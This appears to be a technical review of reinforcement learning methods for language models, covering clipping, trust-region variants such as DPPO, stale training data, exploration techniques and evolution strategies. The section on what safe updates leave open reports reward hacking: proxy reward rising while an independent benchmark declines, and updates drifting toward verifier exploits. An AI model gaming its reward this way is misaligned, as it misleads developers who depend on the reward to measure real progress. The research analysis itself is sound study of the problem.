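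Other refinements have the same problem. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with answers of 4,096 tokens and a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 at each token. The classical bound on the error is 1,677. The paper's best bound is 4.1, 409 times smaller but still more than the maximum reward of 1. The example also assumes a total variation distance of 0.05 between the two models' distributions over whole answers. With rewards between 0 and 1, this assumption alone means that the average reward can't change by more than 0.05. So we can be sure that an update does little harm even when we can't prove that it helps.

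### What clipping restrains

TRPO enforces its limit with calculations that are too expensive for large models. Its successor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), uses a simple rule called *clipping*, which GRPO inherited. For each token in the old answers, PPO computes the ratio r of its new probability to its old one and maximizes

$$\min\big(r\,A,\;\mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

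where ε is often 0.2. If a token has a positive advantage, raising its probability improves this expression until r reaches 1.2, and after that there is nothing more to gain. If the advantage is negative, the incentive to lower the probability stops at 0.8.

Total variation distance is half the average of |r − 1| over the old model's choices, so clipping in effect tests this distance using a single token. Qi and colleagues argue that this is a bad test when a vocabulary contains many rare tokens. For instance, clipping stops a token's probability from rising from 0.0001 to 0.01, halting it at 0.00012, but allows a fall from 0.99 to 0.80, which moves nearly 20 times as much probability as the full rise would. If clipping were the only limit, the rare token would need 26 rounds of sampling and training to reach 0.01. In practice, updates to other tokens can speed up or slow the rise, because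 they change the same weights.

The tokens that clipping holds back are often useful. Qi and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO and found that the tokens clipped most at step 50 included punctuation and common words, but also numbers, mathematical symbols, and words such as "Wait", "Since" and "Instead" that begin a new step in an argument. In a smaller model, removing both clipping limits for tokens with a probability below 0.1 made learning substantially faster. Removing only the upper limit helped little. Removing only the lower limit sped up early learning, but the model's outputs later became less varied and its reward fell.

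Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO) blocks an update to a token only if the model has already moved too far at that point and the update would push it further. The simplest version measures distance as the change in the sampled token's probability. This is a lower bound on the total variation distance, but a version that tracked the 20 most probable tokens performed about the same.

To test stability, Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 maths problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a sound method should approach 100% accuracy on them. DPPO nearly reached 100%, while methods with no trust region collapsed despite very low learning rates. At most 0.5% of updates caused the collapse. Each involved a token from a below-average answer whose probability had already fallen by more than 0.5, and training lowered it further. Blocking only those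 updates prevented the collapse.

The starting point for measuring distance also matters. Training systems usually generate text with one program and compute updates with another, and the two give slightly different probabilities for identical weights. DPPO was stable when it measured distance from the probabilities the generating program had used, but collapsed when it measured distance from probabilities the training program had recomputed.

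In five larger experiments on models with 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster than GRPO and ended with higher scores. In most of these runs, the version based on total variation had a threshold of 0.2. PPO's lower limit lets a token lose a fifth of its probability, which is never more than 0.2, so this version was no stricter than PPO about decreases. It would have allowed the fall from 0.99 to 0.80. Its gains therefore probably came from loosening the limits on rare tokens, not from tightening them on common ones. The version based on KL divergence had a threshold of 0.05 and would have stopped that fall, which has a KL divergence of about 0.18.

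### Other ways to set the limit

DPPO is all or nothing: an update has full strength on one side of the threshold and none on the other. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, replaced the cut-off with a smooth penalty. When an update moves a token's probability away from its old value, they multiply its strength by

$$w = 1-\frac{|\pi-\mu|}{\delta}$$

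where π and μ are the token's new and old probabilities and δ is the threshold. The update has half strength halfway to the threshold and none at the threshold. Beyond it the weight is negative, which pulls the probability back. An earlier method did the same with PPO's ratio, but the weights could become enormous. For the rise from 0.0001 to 0.01, a limit of 0.2 on the ratio gives a weight of −494, while a limit of 0.2 on the probability gives 0.95. Yao and colleagues report more stable and efficient training across several model sizes.

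DPPO also judges whether an update moves the model further from the old one by the sampled token alone. Probabilities must sum to 1, so changing one changes others, and the whole distribution can move closer to the old one even as the sampled token's probability moves further from its old value. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for whether the next step will raise the KL divergence, and blocks only the steps that would. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) treats PPO, DPPO and similar methods as combinations of a distance measure and a way to estimate it. The best combination it tested used KL divergence and weighted each token's contribution by its old probability. Its average scores were 50% higher than standard GRPO's on maths benchmarks and 14% higher on coding.

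All these methods compare the new model with the one that generated the data, but this comparison has no effect in the common setup where the loop generates fresh answers after every update. The two models are then identical when the update is computed, so every ratio is 1 and clipping never activates. Fresh data makes the direction of an update more accurate, but it doesn't limit the size of the step. In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) used GRPO this way to train a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. The model improved at first, then drifted far from its starting point and collapsed.

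They proposed a limit that needs no ratio. For a small change of size δ to an outcome with probability p, they proved that the KL divergence is at least about

$$\frac{\delta^2}{2p(1-p)}$$

so the same change costs about 25 times as much at p = 0.99 as at p = 0.5. Their method, Likelihood-Gated Policy Optimization (LGPO), skips the answers that the current model finds most predictable, those whose tokens have a geometric mean probability above about 0.86. The formula also singles out very improbable outcomes, but skipping improbable answers as well brought no benefit. LGPO stayed stable with a single update per batch, where GRPO had collapsed. With several updates per batch it roughly matched GRPO, averaging 26.0% against 25.5% on maths benchmarks for one model and 34.0% against 33.0% for another, and took about 18% less time. The models had at most 3 billion parameters, and it is unclear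 whether the same threshold would suit larger ones.

A trust region isn't always necessary. A variant of GRPO that doesn't divide advantages by their standard deviation stayed stable for 300 steps without clipping. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its smaller updates.

### How old can the data be?

Generating answers takes up much of the time in reinforcement learning, so developers want to make many updates from each batch. But the data becomes *stale* as the model moves away from the version that wrote it. *BAPO* (2025) reports that under GRPO, as staleness increases, the model's outputs usually lose variety faster, clipping blocks more tokens, and training becomes less stable. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) found that accuracy fell for every algorithm it tested when updates per batch rose from 4 to 16.

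*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (Tian, Xie and Wei, 2026) went much further, with 1,024 updates per batch. Each run made 4,096 updates, so the model generated new answers only four times. The table gives average accuracy on five maths benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO, 4 updates per batch | GRPO, 1,024 | Modified GRPO, 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.6% | 18.3% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29.5% | 25.5% | 29.7% |
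| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3% | 41.8% | 48.0% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 66.1% | 60.2% | 68.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.3% | 41.2% | 48.2% |

Ordinary GRPO lost between 4 and 9 points but didn't collapse. Clipping kept training stable by blocking more and more of the old data, which also stopped the model from learning. When Tian and colleagues widened the ratio's allowed range from 0.8–1.2 to 0–5, the model learned quickly and then collapsed partway through training.

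They traced the collapse to answers with a negative advantage. Training had made some tokens in these answers less than one ten-thousandth as probable as when the old model wrote them. Ignoring those tokens didn't help, but ignoring the tokens after them did. Once the model has become very unlikely to write the first half of an answer, the second half shows behavior in a situation the model almost never reaches. GRPO checks each token separately, so it keeps making large updates on the second half. The modified version drops the whole answer if it contains one such token. It matched or beat standard GRPO on four of the five models and cut training time by a factor of 1.53 on average. The results come from the checkpoint in each run that did best on the benchmarks themselves, which inflates every method's scores and can hide a late collapse.

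Li and colleagues reached the same remedy from theory. The bounds on the error depend on the largest change at any token, and ignoring that token leaves the change in place. They therefore discard an answer if any token's KL divergence exceeds a threshold. In their experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model, clipping made training less stable, while discarding whole answers kept it stable. However, this rule is biased against long answers. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, the rule discards about 10% of 1,000-token answers and 55% of 8,000-token ones. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) also corrects for how probable the earlier part of an answer has become. Its method beat another designed for stale data by 1.4 points in a test with very old data.

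Even with the fix, too many updates per batch lower accuracy. In Tian and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy fell from 48.0% with 1,024 updates per batch to 46.1% with 2,048 and 45.7% with 4,096. In the last case, every training answer came from the base model, yet accuracy was only 1.6 points below standard GRPO's. This fits the evidence that much of what a model learns through reinforcement learning is already among the base model's outputs.

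Other experiments broke down much sooner. In *Sampler Replay* (2026), models with under a billion parameters trained on data up to 63 updates old, and otherwise effective methods failed unless they gave stale tokens less weight. On one of the two tasks, only one method improved the reward. Giving tokens less weight also makes updates smaller, so the benefit may have come partly from the model moving more slowly. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) found that runs with different random seeds had nearly identical learning curves and all collapsed at the same batch, so collapse in that set-up was a predictable result of the settings.

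*RLAX* (2025), a system for large-scale training, accepted data up to 32 updates old in its main run with no slowdown in learning per step. But stale data slowed learning in a test with a 3-billion-parameter model and only ten training examples. The paper recommends trial runs for each new workload.

The number of updates since an answer was generated is a poor guide to whether the model can still safely train on it. A thousand small updates may move the model less than sixteen large ones, and a few badly placed changes can do more damage than small changes spread widely. It makes more sense to measure how far the model's probabilities have moved and to discard answers the current model would hardly ever write.

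### What a safe update leaves open

Every reward in these formulas is the proxy reward, so they guarantee steady improvement only in that reward. If the verifier accepts an exploit, updates that meet the guarantee can move the model steadily towards the exploit.

Qi and colleagues saw something like this when they trained a 4-billion-parameter chat model against a learned reward model. Under DPPO, the reward rose from 51.3 at step 150 to 70.3 at step 450. But the later versions did worse than the step-150 version on AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. They attributed this to reward hacking and reported the step-150 version, which won 80.9% of comparisons after a correction for length. The version trained with GRPO in the same experiment won 77.1%. DPPO's better result depended on checking the model against a second measure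 and using an earlier version.

Looser limits on rare tokens could make this problem worse. If an exploit begins with a token whose probability is 0.0001, clipping spreads its rise to 0.01 over many rounds, while a threshold of 0.2 on the change in probability allows that rise in one round. Looser limits also help rare correct approaches, and the experiments above don't show which effect is larger. Limiting each round's change doesn't limit total drift, because each change is measured from the latest model. Some developers guard against exploits by adding a penalty on KL divergence from the base model.

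Trust-region theory also does not cover where to look for candidate answers. If a model never samples a right answer to a problem, training has no success to reinforce, however large a change the trust region allows.

A common way to make a model try more things is an *entropy bonus*, a reward for spreading probability more evenly over the next token. *TRE* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains why this often backfires in language models. The vocabulary has about 150,000 tokens, nearly all of them wrong at any given point, so the bonus moves some probability to nonsense. If it adds a 0.1% chance at each step of a token that ruins the answer, 37% of 1,000-token answers avoid such a token, but only 0.03% of 8,192-token answers do. In the paper's experiments on maths problems, mild bonuses helped when answers were limited to 512 tokens, but every bonus hurt once the limit reached 4,096.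 On Countdown, with a 512-token limit, the strongest bonus reduced accuracy from 64% to about zero.

Their alternative applies the bonus only to plausible tokens, either the two most probable or the smallest set that holds 99% of the probability. They also call this set a trust region, although it contains tokens rather than models. The restricted bonus did better than both plain PPO and the ordinary bonus on maths, Countdown and a chat task. It widens the search only among continuations that are already likely under the model, so it helps little when the right step is one the model almost never takes.

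## How can a loop sample more widely, and what has that gained?

A loop can't learn from right answers it never samples. Researchers have tried to reach more of them by using tree search, adjusting the temperature, drawing hundreds of samples, prompting for different approaches, rewarding novelty and choosing problems more carefully. Tree search is the oldest of these methods and first succeeded in board games.

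### How tree search improves on a first guess

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. Its network looks at a position and gives each legal move a *prior*, the probability of playing it, along with an estimate of who will win. A tree search then simulates hundreds of continuations. At each position in a simulation, the search picks the move with the highest value of

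$$Q(a)+c\,\pi(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}$$

Here Q(a) is the average result of earlier simulations that tried move a, π(a) is the move's prior, n(a) is how many simulations have tried it, N is the number of simulations so far, and c is a constant. The second term favours moves that have a high prior and that the search has rarely tried. When the search ends, the share of simulations that tried each move is usually a better distribution than the prior, because it reflects what happened several moves later. Training then shifts the network's prior towards these shares, as in expert iteration.

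DeepMind's engineers designed this rule by hand, but Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that it approximately solves a standard optimization problem. The shares come close to the distribution y that maximizes

$$\sum_a q(a)\,y(a)-\lambda_N\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,y),\qquad \lambda_N\approx \frac{c}{\sqrt N}$$

The first part rewards high-value moves, and the second pulls the solution back towards the prior. The pull weakens roughly as 1/√N, so the search moves further from the network's first guess as it runs more simulations. Suppose a position has two legal moves and c is 1. The usual move has a prior of 99% and a value of 0.5, and the rare one has a prior of 1% and a value of 0.6. The solution y gives the rare move a probability of 2% after 25 simulations, 11% after 100, 51% after 400 and 75% after 1,600. It never gives zero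 probability to a move the prior allows, because this form of the KL divergence would then be infinite.

The search can still miss a good move if the move's prior is tiny. For an untried move, the second term in AlphaZero's rule is cπ√N. If c is 1 and the prior is 0.0001, this term takes a million simulations to reach 0.1. At the start of each search during self-play, AlphaZero therefore mixes in random noise that makes up a quarter of the new prior and falls mostly on a few moves. If the noise gives the neglected move a weight of 10%, its prior rises to about 0.025 and the term reaches 0.1 after only 16 simulations. A bad move soon gets a low value and the search mostly stops trying it, so the noise affects which moves the search considers more than which it recommends.

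With few simulations, the visit shares are a crude approximation, and a promising move may need many more visits before its share reflects its value. Grill and colleagues replaced the shares with the exact solution. Their version beat the original algorithm on Atari games and simulated control tasks, most clearly when the search was short.

### Adjusting the temperature during training

Most work on language models changes how the model samples whole answers instead of searching through them move by move. In an early example, *B-STAR* (December 2024), Zeng, Huang and colleagues varied the settings as training went on. They first studied why self-training stalls after a few rounds. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition maths for nine rounds, drawing 32 samples per problem at a temperature of 1. When they kept every solution with the right final answer, the equations in those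 solutions became much less varied. The chance of solving a problem within 32 attempts rose at first, then fell nearly to the level of a model trained only on the original solutions.

They proposed a *balance score* for the answers that a loop selects for each problem:

$$b=\min\!\left(\frac{n'}{n^*},\,1\right)\cdot\frac{n'}{n}$$

where n is the number of selected answers, n′ is the number of distinct correct ones among them, and n\* is a target. With a target of eight, selecting only two answers, both correct, scores 0.25. Selecting 64 answers of which 16 are correct also scores 0.25, because most of the training data would be wrong. Selecting ten with eight correct scores 0.8.

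Before each round, B-STaR tries several temperatures and reward thresholds on a few hundred problems and keeps the combination with the highest average score. In the maths run, the chosen temperature rose from 0.5 in the first round to 1.1 by the fifth, and the threshold fell slightly. Early on, the model made too many mistakes at high temperatures, and later it produced too many similar solutions at low ones. Part of the rise in temperature therefore only made up for the variety that the model had lost through training.

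B-STaR scored 27.8% on the MATH benchmark, compared with 23.2% for the same kind of training with fixed settings. On school arithmetic, the scores were 53.8% and 46.8%. B-STaR's pass@32 on MATH was also higher, at 67.2% against 62.6%. Even the best fixed settings Zeng and colleagues found in a search did worse. With a stronger starting model, Llama-3.1-8B, B-STaR's advantage shrank to 1.4 points on MATH and 1.9 on arithmetic.

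### Drawing hundreds of samples

In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) drew far more samples without changing the temperature. They started from ProRL v2, the 1.5-billion-parameter model from the dispute over prolonged training. It had stopped improving after 3,000 steps with 16 samples per problem. They continued training one copy with 512 samples per problem and another with 16 for comparison.

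| Further training | Total samples | Hours | Maths | Code | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 61.7 | 52.0 | 61.3 |
| 16 per problem | 10.4 million | 134 | 62.0 | 52.7 | 61.5 |
| 512 per problem | 11.2 million | 98 | 62.6 | 53.3 | 62.7 |
| 512 per problem | 20.0 million | 174 | 63.0 | 54.2 | 63.1 |

Larger groups helped even with about the same number of samples, but the gains were small. The full run added 1.3 to 2.2 points to the starting scores. After about 140 hours, the method with larger groups scored a third of a percentage point higher than the other across more than 10,000 test problems, a statistically significant difference. With larger groups, the hardware also generated samples about twice as fast, and 62% of the samples came from groups with both right and wrong answers, up from 41%. On a few benchmarks neither method improved consistently, and Liu and colleagues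 suggest that even 512 samples may be too few for some hard problems. They tested only the two group sizes on real models, so it is unclear where the benefit levels off.

Their theory offers another reason for large groups. An update raises the probability of right answers in the sample and lowers that of wrong ones, but it also affects answers outside the sample. When the sampled rewards are positive on balance, the update pushes these other answers down, including the right ones. In a simplified model where each answer is a single token, the expected size of this side effect for an answer with probability p is proportional to

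$$p^2(1-p)^N$$

If an answer has probability p, the chance that N samples all miss it is (1 − p)^N. For an answer with 1% probability, this chance falls from 85% with 16 samples to 0.6% with 512. This may partly explain why training with small groups of samples loses rare solutions. In a simulation with 10,000 correct tokens among 128,000, small groups caused some correct tokens to lose probability, while with very large groups all of them gained probability.

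### Different wording and different approaches

Drawing more samples is an inefficient way to find a new approach if the model nearly always chooses the same one. Suppose a model uses approach A on 99% of its attempts at a problem, and A never works. It uses approach B on the other 1%, and B works half the time. Drawing 64 ordinary samples gives a 27% chance of at least one correct answer, because nearly all of them use A and differ only in their variable names and explanations. Drawing four samples that each follow a different approach, one of them B, gives a 50% chance.

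Gurung and colleagues tested two ways to get different approaches to a problem from the model itself. In the first, GROOT, the model draws up a tree of the decisions involved in solving the problem, such as which algorithm to use and then which data structure, and picks several distinct paths through it. In the second, adapted from *verbalized sampling*, the model lists several approaches with an estimated probability for each. In both cases, the model then gets each approach as a hidden instruction in a separate prompt and writes a full solution as though it had thought of the approach unaided. An automatic filter discards responses that mention the instruction. The model trains on the correct solutions with the original problem as the prompt, so it has to learn to choose these approaches without being told.

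Training used only *frontier* problems, the programming problems that the 4-billion-parameter model had solved in at most two of 64 ordinary attempts. The table shows the trained models' scores on frontier problems from two other benchmarks, averaged over the two.

| Training data | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.2% | 0.9% | 5.2% |
| 4 independent samples per problem | 0.2% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
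| 64 independent samples | 0.2% | 1.8% | 6.5% |
| 64 independent samples, temperature 1.5 | 0.3% | 2.1% | 7.9% |
| 4 samples from a tree | 1.4% | 6.7% | 15.5% |
| 4 samples from a list | 1.8% | 7.6% | 17.5% |
| 4 from a tree, wrong answers only | 1.1% | 5.0% | 12.8% |
| 4 from a list, wrong answers only | 1.1% | 5.4% | 14.8% |

The number of correct examples doesn't explain the difference, since the tree method supplied 220 and the list method 194, while the 64 independent samples supplied 749, or 1,080 at the higher temperature. The extra planning prompt adds about a quarter to the sampling compute, but that doesn't explain the difference either, since doubling the independent samples from four to eight raised pass@64 only to 5.3%. In a test with a longer token limit, training on the small model's own diverse samples gave pass@64 scores of 20.1% and 22.8%, compared with 13.4% for training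 on four independent samples from a 235-billion-parameter teacher.

The gains have limits. On the hardest group of problems in one benchmark, the tree method raised pass@64 only from 2.0% to 2.4%. On the full test sets, pass@64 rose by seven or eight points, but pass@1 fell from 21.8% to 20.6% with the tree and 20.9% with the list. The drop probably came from answers that hit the length limit. With the longer limit, both methods scored slightly higher at pass@1 than training on independent samples.

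Reinforcement learning also reduced the lead. On the frontier problems, it raised the base model's pass@64 to 11.4% and the tree-trained model's to 18.0%, but lowered the list-trained model's from 17.5% to 16.0%. With a second model, Nemotron3-Nano-4B, the three starting points ended close together, at 33.6% for the list, 33.3% for independent samples and 31.0% for the tree. For that model, diverse data mainly made learning faster. The list-trained version reached a validation pass@8 of 40% after 28 steps of reinforcement learning, while the untrained version needed 68.

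### Why wrong answers helped

Surprisingly, training only on wrong diverse answers beat training on correct independent ones. A program can use the right algorithm and still fail because it mishandles one case. Training on it makes that algorithm more likely, and another attempt may get the details right. This matters most for pass@64, where one success in 64 attempts is enough. Wrong answers from independent sampling gave almost no benefit, with a pass@64 of 5.5%, so failed attempts aren't useful in themselves. For both methods, correct answers were better than wrong ones by about three points.

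Length may also be part of the explanation. About 3% of the base model's answers hit the 8,000-token limit, compared with 28% for the tree and 33% for the list after training on diverse answers. The trained models thus reasoned at much greater length, which often helps on hard problems whatever the approach. The comparison between right and wrong answers doesn't separate this effect from that of variety.

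Gurung and colleagues found a similar pattern in a task with no right answer, planning about the next 200 words of a novel. They scored each plan by how much it improved the model's prediction of the real text. When given 32 attempts per passage, the model trained on plans from the list method produced at least one plan with a 15% improvement for 4.1% of passages, compared with 2.0% for the base model and 2.1% after training on independently sampled plans.

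### Rewarding novelty

A loop can also pay the model for answers that differ from its other answers. The difficulty is to measure difference in a way that ignores wording. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, used the model's own internal activity. As a network reads a text, it turns each token into a long list of numbers, its hidden state, which reflects what the token means in context. They averaged these over an answer to get a vector h and defined its novelty as

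$$h^{\top}\Big(\lambda I+\sum_j h_jh_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1}h$$

where the h_j are the vectors of the answers already chosen, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse defined. The score is low if earlier answers already point in the same direction. For example, if λ is 1 and nine earlier answers share one direction, with vectors of length 1, another answer in that direction scores 0.1 and one at right angles scores 1.

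Tuyls and colleagues first tested the score without any training. They generated a large pool of answers and used the score to choose which ones to send to the verifier. For a 14-billion-parameter model, this cut the number of checks needed to find a correct answer by roughly half on several benchmarks. The weakest models got no benefit or did worse, perhaps because their hidden states carry less useful information. The score also didn't help when the pool came from high-temperature sampling. The researchers suspect this is because incoherent answers look novel without being correct.

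They then added the score to the reward in GRPO as a bonus, comparing each answer with the others in its group. Ordinary GRPO did worse than the base model at large k, as in earlier studies, while GRPO with the bonus matched or beat the base model. On the 2024 AIME, the model trained with the bonus solved as many problems in 80 attempts as the ordinary GRPO model did in 256. Its answers were also less probable under the base model, which suggests that the training did more than sharpen the base model. The bonus usually beat a simpler method that gives larger rewards to improbable answers, though on AIME it was slightly behind until 64 attempts.

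A novelty bonus helps only if the model happens to write something new. Tuyls and colleagues also tried steering each answer away from the previous ones as the model wrote it, by raising the probability of tokens that would lead to unfamiliar hidden states. On 200 hard maths problems, steering solved fewer than ordinary sampling at small budgets and overtook it only after about 500 to 640 attempts. It also needs at least one extra pass through the network for every token. Asking the model for different approaches before it starts writing seems to need less compute, although no experiment here compares the two directly.

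Like a higher temperature, these methods can produce new exploits as well as new solutions. The benefits above were seen on maths and programming tasks where the checks are fairly reliable.

### Bringing distant problems within reach

A loop can choose problems that are only slightly beyond what the model can do, instead of searching further on each problem. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) began each round by drawing 256 samples for every training problem and noting when the first correct one appeared. They called a problem "Frontier" if the first correct sample came between the 33rd and the 256th, and "Beyond" if all 256 failed. A teacher model then wrote worked solutions for ten problems from just inside the Frontier group and the ten Beyond problems that seemed closest to solvable. The model trained on these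 solutions, and then with GRPO on problems of varying difficulty, including some it could already sometimes solve. After three rounds, many problems from the Beyond group had become solvable.

Across five models and three maths benchmarks, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 test cases that the base models had failed in all 256 attempts, the trained models solved 226. They also failed 38 cases that the base models had solved, which gives a rough idea of how much of the change is due to luck or forgetting.

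Some of the improvement may not come from new reasoning. One of the five models, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, solved none of the 2024 AIME problems on its first attempt in these tests, although DeepSeek had reported 86% for it. The tests probably cut its reasoning short, so training may have raised its score partly by teaching it to finish in time, as Yang found in other models. The results for the older Qwen2.5 models are more convincing because those models normally write shorter answers. One of them improved from 46.7% to 60.0% on the 2024 AIME and from 53.3% to 63.3% on the 2025 AIME. The method also relies on more than the model's own outputs, because the teacher's solutions supply what the model couldn't find alone.

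### How much breadth a model needs

Every attempt at a new approach uses compute that could have improved a promising one. In *Know Thy Reasoner*, Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026) argue that the right balance between the two depends on how varied the model's attempts already are. Their analysis separates choosing an approach from carrying it out. For a 90% chance of finding the best approach, a loop needs about 3 samples if the model uses that approach half the time, 10 if it uses it one time in five, and 45 if it uses it one time in twenty. With 16 attempts, the loop would have about 13 left for refinement in the first case and none in the last.

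Each of eight models made 16 attempts per problem on 1,024 hard maths problems. In one condition, the attempts were independent samples. In the others, the model wrote 32 short openings, kept the six most distinct, and used the remaining attempts to improve on failures, either by branching at uncertain tokens or by criticizing its own answer and trying again. The table shows the share of problems solved.

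| Model | Independent | Branching | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B, base | 90.0% | 63.8% | 64.1% |
| Qwen-3 4B, instruct | 91.2% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Qwen-3 4B, reinforcement learning | 68.9% | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| OLMo-3 7B, base | 85.1% | 90.7% | 88.3% |
| OLMo-3 7B, instruct | 68.0% | 81.5% | 80.9% |
| OLMo-3 7B, reinforcement learning | 72.0% | 83.0% | 78.1% |
| Nemotron-3 30B, base | 92.8% | 77.3% | 83.2% |
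| Nemotron-3 30B, instruct | 49.9% | 64.4% | 69.4% |

A base model is trained only to predict text, and an instruct model is trained further to follow instructions. Refinement badly hurt two of the three base models and helped or made little difference to all the others. The base models also gave more varied answers than the instruct models, measured by the number of distinct kinds of answer each gave to the same question. But refinement helped the OLMo base model despite its varied answers. The Nemotron instruct model's large gain is hard to interpret because the model often ran out of tokens before answering.

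There is less evidence from training. Choraria and colleagues trained the base and instruct versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on answers collected either by independent sampling or by branching. Branching lowered the base version's best accuracy from 27% to 16%. The instruct version did about as well with branching as without it, scoring 59% against 61% on 128 problems. They had not tuned branching for training, so it might do better with other settings.

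They conclude that instruct models, whose answers vary little, should do more refinement. In the programming experiments, however, an instruct model from the same Qwen family gained a lot from trying more approaches. The maths problems left less room for such gains, because the instruct model's usual approaches already solved 91% of them within 16 attempts. The frontier programming problems had rarely been solved and often needed a different approach. The best breadth therefore depends on the problem as well as the model. A model whose ordinary samples vary little may also still be able to describe several approaches when asked.

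## How large should random changes to a model's weights be?

Higher temperatures, larger groups and prompts for new approaches vary the outputs of a fixed model, while an *evolution strategy* varies the model's weights. It makes copies of the model, adds a small random number to every weight in each copy, and scores the copies on the task. The typical size of these numbers is the *perturbation scale*, σ, which determines how far from the original weights the search reaches.

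A model that samples its answers makes a random choice at every token. A copy with altered weights usually writes its most probable token each time, so all the randomness comes from the single draw of its weights. That draw affects the copy's answers to every problem, and the copy receives one score for all of them, so the method can't attribute the reward to particular answers or tokens. But it doesn't need backpropagation, which uses a lot of memory to calculate how each weight affected the reward.

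### Fisher's argument and the one-fifth rule

Biologists met the question of step size long before computer scientists did. In a model that Ronald Fisher published in 1930, and that *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* sets out formally, an organism is a point in a space with one dimension for each trait. Its fitness depends only on its distance z from an optimum. A mutation moves the point a distance r in a random direction, and it helps only if the point ends up closer to the optimum. With a large number of traits n, the chance of that is about

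$$P \approx 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{r\sqrt{n}}{2z}\right)$$

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x standard deviations. With 100 traits, a mutation of length 0.02z helps 46% of the time, one of length 0.2z helps 16% of the time, and one of length 0.4z only 2.3%. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to the direction of the optimum, so a mutation moves the organism mostly sideways, and a long sideways step leaves it further away. More traits make this worse. With 10,000 of them, even the mutation of length 0.02z helps only 16% of the time. *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum* calls the resulting slowdown a "cost of complexity".

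Fisher concluded that adaptation proceeds mainly by small mutations. *The inclusive fitness controversy* recounts the geneticist Motoo Kimura's objection that small improvements often disappear from a population by chance, while larger ones are more likely to spread. H. Allen Orr later reconciled the two views by showing that large steps matter early, when the organism is far from the optimum, and that the useful steps shrink as it gets closer.

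The engineer Ingo Rechenberg turned similar reasoning into a rule for computers. His evolution strategy made one altered copy of a parent and kept whichever was better. *Linear Convergence of Comparison-based Step-size Adaptive Randomized Search* (2013) explains the trade-off in choosing σ. If σ is tiny, about half the copies beat the parent, but each improves on it very little. If σ is large, hardly any beat it. On a problem equivalent to Fisher's, progress is fastest when about 27% of copies beat the parent. According to *Linear Convergence on Positively Homogeneous Functions* (2013), Rechenberg's target of one in five was a compromise between that figure and the best success rate on a second test problem, a narrow corridor.

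The *one-fifth rule* raises σ when more than a fifth of copies succeed and lowers it when fewer do. In the simple version in *Theory of Parameter Control for Discrete Black-Box Optimization* (2018), the program multiplies σ by a factor F > 1 after each success and divides it by the fourth root of F after each failure, so one success and four failures leave σ unchanged.

### An evolution strategy for language models

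Earlier work on neural networks with a few million weights used 10,000 copies or more per update, and most researchers assumed that models with billions of weights were out of reach. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, managed with 30. Each update has four steps:

1. For each copy i, draw a list ε_i of random numbers from a standard normal distribution, one per weight, and set the copy's weights to θ + σε_i, where θ stands for the parent's weights.
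2. Let each copy answer the training problems, always choosing the most probable token, and record its average reward R_i.
3. Convert the rewards to z-scores, Z_i, by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.
4. Move the parent by the weighted average of the random changes, and discard the copies.

With N copies and a step size α, the update is

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta+\alpha\cdot\frac{Z_1\epsilon_1+Z_2\epsilon_2+\dots+Z_N\epsilon_N}{N}$$

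Suppose four copies score 40%, 42%, 44% and 46%. Their z-scores are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, so the parent moves towards the two better copies and away from the two worse. The formula doesn't include the parent's own score, and the parent would make the same move if every copy scored 20 points lower.

Qiu and colleagues compared this method with PPO and GRPO on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number, and gave each method the same number of attempts at training problems.

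| Model | Untrained | PPO | GRPO (groups of 30) | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.7% | 14.2% | 14.8% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.0% | 20.1% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2% | 55.1% | 52.8% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2% | 35.3% | 38.8% | 51.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

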